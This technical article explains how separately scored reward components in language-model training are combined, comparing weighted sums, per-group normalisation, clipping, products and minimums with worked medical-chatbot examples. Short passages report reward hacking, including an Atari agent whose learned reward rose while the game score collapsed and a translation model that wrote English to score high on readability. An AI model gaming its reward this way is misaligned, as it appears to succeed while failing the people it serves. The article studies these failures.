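# Recombining decomposed reward and value models: sums, minimums, monotonic mixing and what gets lost

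## Reward models, value models and what it means to recombine them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, as a substitute for human judgement. During training, the system being trained produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Often a single score covers accuracy, safety, clarity and politeness. In a decomposed design, developers split the judgement into parts and have a separate model score each part. Each separately scored part is a component, and the function that combines the component scores into one number is the aggregation rule.

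There are many ways to combine component scores into the single number that training needs. A sum, a minimum and a learned formula can rank different answers first, even when the component scores are the same. The question is whether any of these rules produces a signal that still tracks what people care about when a model is trained hard to maximize it.

### Learning a score from comparisons

People usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to put a number on either. The standard training data therefore consist of a prompt, two answers to it and a mark for the one that a person preferred. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual recipe. Developers take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs one number, r(y), for an answer y. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests, then links these numbers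 to people's choices. It gives each item a positive strength and takes the chance that one item beats another to be its share of their combined strength. With strength written as e^r, the chance that people prefer answer y to answer z is

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the network to minimize −log P(preferred beats rejected) over the whole dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

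The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 101. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) therefore describes the model as identifiable only up to an additive constant. Both answers in a training pair respond to the same prompt, so the network can add a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss. As a result, a score of 4 on one question and 2 on another need not mean that the first answer is better.

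*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured the effect of this free constant. The researchers ran six open reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the top-scoring 30 percent of answers across all prompts. The kept answers had mean ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random pick. The researchers then subtracted from each score the model's average score on reference answers to the same prompt. This didn't change the order within any prompt, but it lowered the mean rating of the kept answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The constants had evidently carried some information about which prompts had good answers, although the comparison formula doesn't require them to. In a second experiment, the researchers trained small reward models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating.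 At the larger of two sizes, the models with the target selected answers rated 0.118 points higher but ordered answers within a prompt slightly less accurately (75.3 percent of pairs against 76.1).

When a judgement is decomposed, each component's score has its own arbitrary zero point. If a developer adds two component scores, these constants shift the total for every answer to a prompt by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But if the developer takes the lowest component score instead, the constants can change the ranking, because taking the minimum means comparing one component's score directly with another's.

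In the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between two answers' scores measures how reliably judges agree on which is better, not how much the difference matters. Suppose judges agree 95 percent of the time about which of two answers has better grammar, but split 60 to 40 over which gives safer advice. The grammar model learns a gap of about 2.9 and the safety model a gap of about 0.4. Adding the two scores without rescaling them makes grammar count about seven times as much as safety.

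### Training a policy against the score

The system being trained is the policy, a rule for choosing outputs or actions. In each round, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser changes the policy's parameters to make better-than-expected answers more likely and worse ones less likely. Most implementations also penalise the policy for drifting from its starting model. Lambert gives the training reward as r(y) − λ·KL, where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

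"Better than expected" needs a baseline. One common method, proximal policy optimisation, trains an extra network to supply it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without that network and compares answers with each other:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt (64 of them in the original experiments).
2. The reward model scores each answer.
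3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The optimiser raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the rest.

Four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.22, so their advantages are roughly −1.3, −0.4, +0.4 and +1.3. Subtracting the mean removes any constant that the reward model adds to every score for a prompt, so GRPO suits a reward model trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

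Because of the division, scores of 0.500, 0.502, 0.504 and 0.506 produce exactly the same four advantages as the widely spaced scores above. Lambert notes that this favours prompts on which the answers' scores barely differ, and that some researchers have proposed dropping the division. With a recombined reward, a small error in the aggregation can therefore set the direction of training wherever the scores are close.

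### Rewards and value functions

A reward scores what has happened, while a value function predicts what is still to come. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as the expected sum of rewards from a starting state onwards when the agent follows a given policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T], starting in state s and following the policy

Many treatments multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, though work on language models usually sets it to 1. The Q-function gives the expected total reward after taking a particular action in a state and following the policy from then on.

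A medical chatbot might receive a reward only at the end of a conversation, when someone judges its advice. Asking the patient when the pain began brings no immediate reward, but it can have high value because the reply makes good advice more likely. If retraining makes the chatbot ignore patients' replies, the question loses all its value, even though the rewards stay the same.

Unlike a reward, a value function is therefore specific to a policy. Developers can train a reward model once, on a fixed set of human labels. According to Lambert, the training targets for a value function normally come from the current policy's outputs and change as the policy changes. Two value functions learned under different policies predict the results of different behavior, so adding them is riskier than adding two rewards.

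### Four ways to split a judgement

The most familiar way to split a reward is by criterion. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question and label each one by importance. A second model judged answers against these criteria, and the result served as the reward for GRPO training with 16 answers per prompt. A reward that comes from a judge model's verdicts on written criteria is called a rubric reward.

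A chain of reasoning can also be split into steps for scoring, because a model can reach the right answer through a wrong argument. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a reward based only on the final answer may score such a path well, and training may then reinforce the bad logic. A process reward model scores each step given the steps before it. The step scores must then be combined into one score for the solution, and the same textbook offers the minimum and the average as simple choices.

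Value functions can be split by source of reward. A delivery robot, for example, might gain reward for delivering parcels and lose it for using battery power and for collisions. Its designers can train one value function per source, each predicting the total future reward from that source alone, and combine the predictions whenever the robot chooses an action.

Finally, several agents may share one reward, like a team of warehouse robots with a single score for the whole shift. Each agent gets its own value function over what it can observe and do, and a mixing function combines these into a value for the team. Murphy covers two such methods, value decomposition networks and QMIX.

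These splits often occur together. A rubric can apply to each step of a long task, and every criterion can have its own value function.

### Why people decompose

Narrow questions are easier to answer than broad ones. A human or machine judge is less likely to err on "Does the reply tell the patient to call an ambulance?" than on "How good is this reply?" Component scores also let a developer see that an answer lost marks on safety and not on style, and repair that one component without retraining the rest.

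Gunjal and colleagues found some direct evidence for the first point. They took answers that medical practitioners had approved, made deliberately altered versions, and had judge models of various sizes score both. Judges with the written criteria gave the approved answer the higher score more often than judges without them. This held at every model size, and the smallest judges gained the most. The result supports writing the criteria down, but it provides little evidence about how to combine separate scores, because each judge read the whole list and gave one overall score.

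A more ambitious reason is to oversee work too complex for anyone to judge as a whole. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which people first train a simple agent with an ordinary reward model. That agent then helps them evaluate the outputs of a more capable one, which in turn helps with the next. In the paper's example, an agent writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft in full would take people far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel, and people can train an assistant for each with the same method.

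The scheme explicitly assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The user has to combine the assistants' findings into an aggregated evaluation, but the scheme gives no rule for doing so. It also leaves open whether small errors by the assistants grow into larger ones further up the chain. The decomposition has to be exhaustive, because the new agent may push any aspect that nobody assesses in an arbitrary direction. A suggested partial safeguard is to have one agent propose the decomposition and another look for missing aspects.

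### Three tests of faithfulness

Recombination is faithful when the combined score ranks outputs as people would, including outputs that appear only because training optimizes for high scores. We can break this into three tests.

**The ranking test** checks whether the combined score puts existing outputs in the same order as people's preferences. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred output scores higher. The test takes little compute, and most published figures for reward models come from some version of it. The choice of pairs matters a good deal because a model can order answers well within each prompt and still choose worse across prompts, as the HelpSteer results show.

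In the **optimisation test**, researchers train a policy against the combined score, or generate many answers and keep the top-scoring one, and then ask people to judge the results. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the reward model's score keeps climbing while real quality peaks and then declines. Leike and colleagues reproduce a case from Atari games in which researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The reward model's score went up while the game score collapsed. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while what it stands for fails to improve or gets worse. A decomposed reward has several scores that can be inflated, and the aggregation rule determines how much inflating just one of them raises the combined score.

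To pass the **completeness test**, the components must cover everything people care about, so that people are indifferent between any two outputs with identical scores on every component. If people still prefer one, no aggregation rule can reflect that preference, because every rule receives the same inputs for both outputs and returns the same number. The ranking test can miss this gap when the missing quality hardly varies among the outputs people compared.

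### Two medical answers

To compare the rules, suppose a patient describes symptoms to a chatbot and a judge scores two candidate answers from 0 to 1 on three components: triage (whether the answer directs the patient to the right level of care soon enough), information (whether the medical content is correct and useful) and tone (whether the answer is clear and considerate).

| | Triage | Information | Tone |
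|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Answer B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

We assume that the three scales are comparable, though Bradley–Terry training alone would not guarantee this. Neither answer Pareto-dominates the other, because each scores higher than the other on at least one component. The choice depends on whether A's high scores for information and tone can compensate for its low score on triage.

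Which answer should win depends on the patient. If the patient has had pressure in the chest for an hour and the pain has spread to the left arm, a doctor would almost certainly want B sent. A is the better explanation, but a patient who reads it may stay at home. If the patient has a mild cold, the 0.2 may mean only that A leaves out when to see a doctor, and many people would prefer A. The six numbers are the same in both cases, so a fixed rule that receives nothing else must pick the same answer for both patients.

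## Weighted sums: when adding scores is faithful

The simplest aggregation rule multiplies each component score by a weight and adds the results:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Only the ratios between the weights affect the ranking, so we can let the weights add up to 1. In the example of the two medical answers, A wins with equal weights because its scores for triage, information and tone (0.2, 0.9 and 0.9) add up to 2.0, while B's (0.7, 0.6 and 0.6) add up to 1.9. If triage has weight w, A scores 0.9 − 0.7w and B scores 0.6 + 0.1w, however the remaining weight is split between information and tone. B therefore wins only if w exceeds 0.375.

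### Weights as exchange rates

The weights set the rate at which a gain on one component makes up for a loss on another. If triage has a weight of 0.375 and the other two components, information and tone, have 0.3125 each, one point of triage is worth 1.2 points of information or tone. B's lead of 0.5 on triage is then worth 0.6 points, which exactly offsets its deficits of 0.3 on information and 0.3 on tone.

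The rate is the same at every level, so raising triage from 0.1 to 0.2 adds as much to the total as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. People's exchange rates often vary. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, describe a doctor comparing job offers who is indifferent between $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, so living in Los Angeles is worth $20,000 to her. If she would pay more to live there on a higher salary, no fixed rate between dollars and location describes her preferences.

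Bouyssou and Pirlot give a simpler case in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*. Someone may prefer three pairs of pants to three jackets, yet prefer three of each to six pairs of pants. No fixed value per item fits both preferences, because the first implies that a pair of pants is worth more than a jacket and the second implies the reverse. A sum can still fit both if the second three pairs of pants add less value than the first three. Developers sometimes transform reward scores in a similar way before adding them, for instance with a log-sigmoid curve, which flattens as the score rises.

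### When a sum is exact

With bending allowed, the general additive form is

V(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

where each vᵢ converts the level of one attribute into value. Decision theorists have worked out when such a function can reproduce a person's ranking exactly. The classic proof is in Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, which first appeared in 1960, and Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook on decisions with multiple objectives made the result a standard tool. As Smith and Dyer put it, with three or more attributes an additive value function exists if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. (The theorem also assumes that the ranking is complete, consistent and free of sudden jumps. Two attributes need a different condition.)

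Attributes are mutually preferentially independent if, for every subset of them, preferences between options that differ only in that subset don't depend on the levels of the other attributes. The attributes of the doctor's job offers plausibly meet this condition. If she would give up $20,000 to live in Los Angeles when both jobs are prestigious, she would probably also do so when neither is.

An additive function usually can't represent preferences over restaurant meals. Many people want white wine with fish and red wine with steak, so their preference between the wines depends on the main course. An additive function would need v(white) > v(red) to rank the fish dinners correctly and v(red) > v(white) to rank the steak dinners correctly. No numbers satisfy both, so changing the weights or the shape of the value curves doesn't help.

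Reward components rarely reverse direction like the wines, because developers define them so that higher is better, but the right trade-off between components can still depend on another attribute. If we add the seriousness of the symptoms to the medical example as a fourth attribute, B is better at one level of seriousness and A at another. That breaks the condition, so no single set of weights can rank A and B correctly for both patients. A sum may still be faithful within each kind of case, which is why some systems write or learn different weights for different prompts.

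A product can also pass the test. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that taking the exponential of a sum turns it into a product without changing the order of any two options. Adding the logarithms of positive scores therefore ranks sure outcomes in the same order as multiplying the scores.

Despite this equivalence, adding components that were rated one at a time can produce the wrong ranking. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life as its quality (from 0.2 to 1) times the square root of its length in years times a term for consumption. When an analyst asks which quality lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person says 0.6. The correct additive form uses logarithms, which put the midpoint at 0.447. If the analyst adds quality, the square root of length and the consumption term, each rated separately, the sum ranks some lives wrongly.

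For example, with consumption held constant, the person prefers sixteen years at quality 0.4 (0.4 × 4 = 1.6) to one year in perfect health (1 × 1 = 1). If we rescale quality and the square root of length to run from 0 to 1 over the range of 0 to 50 years, and add them with equal weights, the single year scores higher, at 1.14 to 0.82. Other weights would fix this error, but none would order every pair correctly, because the additive form of a ranking is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

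Separate ratings add up properly only under a further condition, difference independence, which requires an improvement on one attribute to be worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer observe that practitioners routinely assume this without saying so. Any reward that adds up scores a judge gave to each criterion alone relies on the same assumption. In the medical example, it would mean that clearer wording is worth as much in an answer with false information as in one with correct information.

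### Gambles

A policy generates answers at random, and training maximises their average reward. Choosing between policies therefore means choosing between gambles, and an additive utility function for gambles requires a stronger condition called additive independence. This condition holds when preferences between gambles depend only on the separate probabilities for each attribute, regardless of which levels occur together.

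Suppose one chatbot gets both the triage and the medical facts right in half of its answers, and both wrong in the other half. A second chatbot always gets exactly one of them right, each equally often. Both have a 50 percent success rate on each component, so any weighted sum gives them the same average reward, even if patients prefer one to the other. Patients might well prefer the first chatbot if advice is useful only when both parts are right, or the second if the harm comes from answers that get both parts wrong.

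Adding the logarithms of scores is also no longer equivalent to multiplying the scores here. Suppose a right component scores 1 and a wrong one 0.25. Adding the logarithms gives both chatbots an average of −1.39, while multiplying the scores gives the first chatbot an average of 0.53 and the second 0.25. The two rules rank individual answers identically but can train different policies.

### Dents in the Pareto frontier

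The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other option Pareto-dominates. A weighted sum with positive weights always selects a point on this frontier, but it can't reach every point. Take three answers with scores on two components only:

| | Triage | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Answer C | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Answer D | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answer E | 0.4 | 0.4 |

All three are on the frontier. With a weight of w on triage and 1 − w on information, C scores 0.1 + 0.8w, D scores 0.9 − 0.8w and E always scores 0.4. The better of C and D always scores at least 0.5, so E loses at every weight, even though many people would choose a passable answer over one that fails badly on one component. On a graph, E lies in a dent in the frontier, below the straight line from C to D. If E scored 0.6 on both components, it would lie above that line and win for weights between 0.375 and 0.625.

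A developer who adjusts the weights to find a compromise will therefore see the best answer jump straight from D to C at w = 0.5. The KL penalty leaves E with some probability, but training still raises the odds of C or D relative to E.

A policy that randomises, giving C half the time and D half the time, has average scores of 0.5 and 0.5, which beat E on both components. Allowing all such mixtures makes the set of achievable average scores convex, so every point on the new frontier is optimal for some set of weights. At equal weights, C, D and every mixture of them tie, so maximising the sum does not favour an even mixture.

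The mixture improves on E only if average scores are what matter. Over many patients it scores well on both components, but each patient receives an answer that is very weak on one of them. Preferring the mixture to E is reasonable under additive independence, but that assumption is hard to defend for medical advice.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

So far the scores have shared a common scale. In practice, a component's influence on training depends on how much its scores vary as well as on its weight. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked this out for GRPO with several rewards added together. For very large groups and equal weights, the correlation between component i and the advantage is

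(σᵢ² + Cᵢ) / (σ · σᵢ)

where σᵢ is the component's standard deviation, σ is the standard deviation of the total and Cᵢ is the sum of the component's covariances with the others. Two uncorrelated components with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. Training almost ignores the component that varies less.

Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect when they trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With standard GRPO, average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing English, which earned 0.99 for readability. A separate judge model preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6 percent of the time. The researchers also tried giving both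 rewards the same spread before adding them. This left the readability score just as easy to exploit but stopped it from dominating the total, and the judge preferred the trained model's translations 68.8 percent of the time.

### Reward gain

Some of the variation in a component's scores reflects real differences between answers, and some is noise from the judge. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, separated the two for rubric rewards. Their judge model answers yes or no to whether a response meets a criterion, and the score D is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus that of "no". For criterion k, they write

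D = a + ΔY + ε

Y is 1 if the response truly meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline a is the average score of responses that fail the criterion. The reward gain Δ is how much higher, on average, the judge scores responses that meet it. The residual ε is the rest of a particular response's score.

If a rubric has K criteria with equal weights, meeting criterion k raises the reward by Δₖ/K on average, where Δₖ is the gain for that criterion, so criteria with larger gains affect the reward more. The researchers used Mistral-7B as the judge on PointRubric, a dataset with a true label for every criterion, and found a mean gain of about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

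They then took two responses, i and j, where i meets more criteria and so should rank higher. The difference in their rewards splits exactly into three terms:

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E

1. The base signal B is the average gain times the difference in the number of criteria met, divided by K. It favours the better response as long as the average gain is positive.
2. The imbalance term G compares the gains of the criteria that only i meets with those that only j meets, after subtracting the average gain from each. It can have either sign.
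3. The residual term E is the average difference between the two responses' residuals.

Suppose a rubric has three criteria with gains of 30, 10 and 8, which average 16, and ignore the residuals. If i meets the last two criteria and j meets only the first, B is 5.3 and G is −9.3, so j wins by 4 points despite being the worse response. If i meets the first two and j meets only the last, B is still 5.3 but G is +5.3, so i, the better response, wins by 10.7 points.

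The measured errors follow this pattern. The table gives the share of pairs that an equal-weight sum of raw scores ranked correctly. The labels in RubricHub-6, a second dataset, come from a model's review.

| Judge and dataset | G above zero | G below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 99.00% | 86.44% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 97.24% | 75.71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 98.08% | 94.25% |
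| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 98.26% | 89.90% |

Equalising the gains is the obvious remedy, but it lowered accuracy when Fan and colleagues tried it. They used the true labels to subtract each criterion's baseline and divide by its gain, which made G zero for every pair. The share of groups whose responses were all in the right order dropped from 75.30 to 70.26 percent with Mistral-7B on PointRubric, and from 36.99 to 21.95 percent with Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6.

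Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the residual, which explains at least part of the loss. Suppose the judge's scores on two criteria have residuals of around 3 points, but the gains are 20 and 2. After the division, meeting either criterion is worth 1 point, but the typical residual is 0.15 on the first and 1.5 on the second. The second criterion, which the judge can barely assess, now contributes most of the noise, whereas in the raw scores its small gain kept its influence low.

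Weights meant to reflect a criterion's importance have the same problem, because a criterion with weight w counts in proportion to wΔ. PointRubric gives hard requirements a weight of 3 and soft ones a weight of 1. Fan and colleagues tested these official weights with two judges and five score transformations. Compared with equal weights, the official weights lowered the share of correctly ordered groups in four of the ten settings and left it unchanged in two, even though the target ranking also used them.

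In the main experiments, the target ranking ordered responses by the number of criteria they met, so the results show how well a sum of noisy scores recovers a count of true verdicts. They don't show whether people would rank the responses that way, which depends on the independence conditions above.

### Clipping extreme scores

Fan and colleagues' own remedy, Dual-Center Clipping, leaves the gains unequal and limits how much any one criterion can contribute:

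1. Pool the scores of all responses to a prompt on all criteria.
2. Split the pooled scores into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimises the total distance of the scores from their cluster's median.
3. Replace every score below the low median with the low median, and every score above the high median with the high median.
4. Average the clipped scores for each response, with weights if desired.

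Each criterion can then shift the difference between two responses by at most the gap between the medians, divided by K. In the example with gains of 30, 10 and 8, a gap of 12 would reduce the gain of 30 to 12. The response that meets two criteria would then win by 18 to 12 before averaging, instead of losing by 18 to 30.

Clipping improved ranking modestly, raising the share of correctly ordered groups from 75.30 to 77.22 percent with Mistral-7B on PointRubric, and from 36.99 to 42.12 percent with Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6. Among pairs with a negative G, it corrected 58 and made 24 correct ones incorrect. Nearly all of the benefit came from the upper limit. Across all four settings, clipping only from above ordered 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 when both limits were used.

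Clipping had a larger effect on training than on ranking accuracy. The researchers trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with three random seeds per method, and scored the results on WritingBench with the benchmark's own critic model. The average score rose from 43.32 before training to 45.83 with raw sums and 52.24 with clipped sums. A small gain in ranking accuracy may matter more in training because optimisation pushes the model towards exactly those responses that earn an extreme score on one criterion, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

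### Normalising each reward before adding

Another approach is to normalise each component within the group of answers before adding them. Ichihara and colleagues did this in their translation experiment, and Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) developed a similar method in *GDPO* (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation). Standard GRPO adds the rewards and normalises the total. GDPO applies the same normalisation to each reward separately, adds the results (with weights if desired) and rescales the sums over the whole batch.

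Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with groups of two answers scored by two pass-or-fail rewards. In one group the answers pass 0 and 1 checks, and in another they pass 0 and 2. If we add the rewards before normalising, both groups produce advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, so passing two checks gives no larger an advantage than passing one. If we normalise each reward before adding, the group with 0 and 2 produces −1.41 and +1.41. These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers.

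GDPO still loses some differences between answers. Suppose two answers in a group pass only one check and a third passes only the other. The two normalised rewards are then exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero for every answer. Liu and colleagues mention this group and state that GDPO gives it non-zero advantages, but that is incorrect when the weights are equal.

In tests, GDPO did better than GRPO, which adds the rewards first. On a tool-use benchmark, averaged over five runs, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 32.8 percent accuracy with GDPO and 30.2 with GRPO, and 80.7 percent of its outputs had the correct format, compared with 76.3. The researchers also trained a small reasoning model to solve maths problems within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition problems, its accuracy was 29.4 percent with GDPO and 23.1 with GRPO. Before training, the model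 scored 29.8 percent but exceeded the limit on 91.5 percent of its answers. GDPO cut that to 6.5 percent and GRPO to 10.8, so GDPO's advantage was mostly that it shortened the answers without losing accuracy.

These results seem to conflict with Fan and colleagues' finding that equalising the gains does harm, perhaps because the two studies used different kinds of reward. Liu and colleagues used programmatic checks of format, length and correctness, which have little noise for normalising to magnify. Fan and colleagues used a judge model's scores, where a small gain can mean that the judge is unreliable on that criterion. If this explanation is right, normalising helps when a small spread comes from the choice of units and hurts when it comes from an unreliable judge. But the studies also measured different things, and neither compared the two kinds of reward directly.

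Normalising also means that the exchange rates between components are no longer fixed. Each component now has an effective weight of one divided by its standard deviation in the group, so the order of two answers can depend on what else the policy wrote. If the group contains only the medical answers A and B, every component contributes the same normalised gap, however large the raw gap, and A wins by two components to one. The result changes if the group also contains two answers that both score 0.45 on triage, with one scoring 0.1 on both information and tone and the other scoring 1.0 on both. The standard deviations become 0.18 for triage and 0.35 for each of the others. B's lead on triage is then worth 2.83 and A's leads on information and tone are worth 1.71 together, so B wins even though the raw scores of A and B are the same as before.

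Normalising also doesn't guarantee that a developer's weights have the intended effect. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 for a larger reasoning model, the share of AIME answers over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model still satisfied the length objective at those weights because it was so much easier to learn than correctness. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

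Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, although the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. The reward is still formally a sum, but the value of brevity now depends on correctness, a dependence that a sum of separate scores leaves out. In *ABot-OCR Technical Report*, Jiang, Gong and colleagues (2026) combined both ideas in a system that transcribes documents. They normalised each reward separately and counted the rewards for well-formed tables and formulas only when the text was accurate enough.

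### Components that overlap or conflict

Covariance between components also changes their influence. In Ichihara and colleagues' formula, if the two components with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have a correlation of −0.2, their covariance is −1. This cancels the smaller component's variance, so that component has zero correlation with the advantage. If the components conflict more strongly, the smaller one's correlation with the advantage turns negative, and training tends to favour answers that are worse on it. When the correlation between the components is −0.2, normalising them before adding gives each a correlation of 0.63 with the advantage.

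Adams, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM*, offer a theorem about what normalising separately can cost. It compares the best policy under separate normalisation with the best policy under joint normalisation, and bounds the loss on the joint objective. For K components and groups of G answers, the bound is

K(K − 1)/(2G) · Σ wₖwₗ |Cov(rₖ, rₗ)| + (K − 1)/G · σ²

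where the sum runs over all pairs of components and σ² measures how far the two kinds of normalised advantage differ. On this account, separate normalisation is safe when the components are nearly uncorrelated. Because the bound uses the absolute value of the covariance, strong agreement between components loosens it as much as strong conflict does.

There are two reasons to doubt the result. First, the bound shrinks towards zero as the groups grow, but repeating the four medical answers above a thousand times would leave the standard deviations unchanged, so normalising would still put B first. Second, the experiments use a measure of alignment between two components that can't exceed 0.25 by definition, yet the reported values go up to 0.9.

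When criteria overlap, an equally weighted sum can count the same quality twice, even if every component has the same spread. Suppose a rubric has three normalised criteria with equal weights. Two measure politeness in different words and always receive the same score, while the third measures accuracy and is uncorrelated with them. By Ichihara and colleagues' formula for normalised rewards, politeness has a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, and accuracy has a correlation of 0.45.

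## Minimums, products and the rules between them and a sum

A weighted sum lets a high score make up for a low one at a fixed rate, however low the low score is. A minimum takes the lowest component score as the total, so no other score can make up for it. Most of the rules in between come from one formula, the power mean. For n positive scores it is

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much a high score can compensate for a low one. At p = 1, the formula is the ordinary average, which ranks answers in the same order as an equally weighted sum. With p between 0 and 1, the formula puts each score through a curve that flattens as the score rises, then adds the results. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the geometric mean, which gives the same ranking as the product of the scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. The table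 shows the results of applying five of these rules to the two medical answers, A (0.2 for triage, 0.9 for information and 0.9 for tone) and B (0.7, 0.6 and 0.6).

| Rule | p | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Square roots, then sum | 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.632 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.545 | 0.632 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.415 | 0.630 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.2 | 0.6 |

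The products behind the geometric means are 0.162 for A and 0.252 for B. B's scores are close together, so its total hardly changes from rule to rule, while A's falls steadily. B overtakes A when p drops below about 0.68. With square roots, A could win if its information and tone scores rose from 0.9 to 0.94. With a product, A would lose even with perfect scores on both, because 0.2 × 1 × 1 is less than 0.252.

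A second route from the average to the minimum is the soft minimum:

S = −β · log((e^(−s₁/β) + … + e^(−sₙ/β)) / n)

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive this formula for an uncertain reward. They show that it approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks to zero. For the medical components, the formula gives totals of 0.609 for A and 0.632 for B when β = 1, and 0.310 for A and 0.624 for B when β = 0.1.

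Rules with less compensation can also select answers in the dents of the Pareto frontier, which a weighted sum misses. Answer E, which scores 0.4 on both triage and information, lost to C (0.9 and 0.1) or D (0.1 and 0.9) at every weight. Its product is 0.16, against 0.09 for both C and D, and its minimum is 0.4, against 0.1. With equal weights, E wins for any exponent below 0.5.

A strict minimum ignores everything except the lowest score. An answer with 0.2 on all three medical components ties with A, even though A is far better on two of them. If every answer in a GRPO group scores 0.2 on triage and higher on the rest, all the rewards are equal, so differences on the other components don't affect training. A refinement called leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on.

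No single exponent suits both the patient with chest pain and the patient with a cold, and changing the exponent only changes which of them gets the worse answer.

### Comparable scores

A developer who replaces a sum with a minimum needs to know more about the scores. Bradley–Terry training does not determine the constant offset in each component's scores. Suppose the triage model adds 0.5 to every answer's score. The sums become 2.5 for A and 2.4 for B, so A still wins. The minimums become 0.7 and 0.6, so A now beats B, and the ranking by product reverses in the same way.

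Suppose instead that the triage model's scores are all ten times as large. Both products grow tenfold, so B still has the larger one. But B now has the larger sum instead of A, and A has the larger minimum instead of B. The components of a sum can therefore have different zeros, but they need a common unit. The components of a product can have different units, but each needs a meaningful zero. Products also fail on negative scores, since two negative scores multiply to a positive number. A minimum needs both a common zero and a common unit.

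Welfare economists drew similar distinctions about combining different people's welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, ranking societies by their worst-off member requires comparing people's levels of welfare. Adding up welfare requires only that gains and losses be comparable between people. Adding up a concave power of welfare, which gives extra weight to the badly off, requires a common zero and a common unit. The same questions arise when one person's welfare has several dimensions, which is closer to combining reward components.

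Even if a judge scores every component from 0 to 1, the scores may not be comparable. A 0.6 for triage may mean the answer is dangerous, while a 0.6 for tone may mean it is slightly brusque. Before taking a minimum, a developer has to check that people regard equal scores on different components as equally bad.

### The log-sigmoid transform

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a rule that deals with the free constants and the compensation together. They started from an explicit goal: the trained policy should produce the answers its starting model would give, restricted to those that are good on every property. For a single property, the derivation has four steps:

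1. Training maximises the average utility u minus γ times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. The best possible policy gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(u(y)/γ).
2. By Bayes' rule, the starting model's answers, given that they are good, have probabilities proportional to π₀(y) · P(good | y). Raising the last factor to the power 1/γ adjusts how strongly the policy favours good answers.
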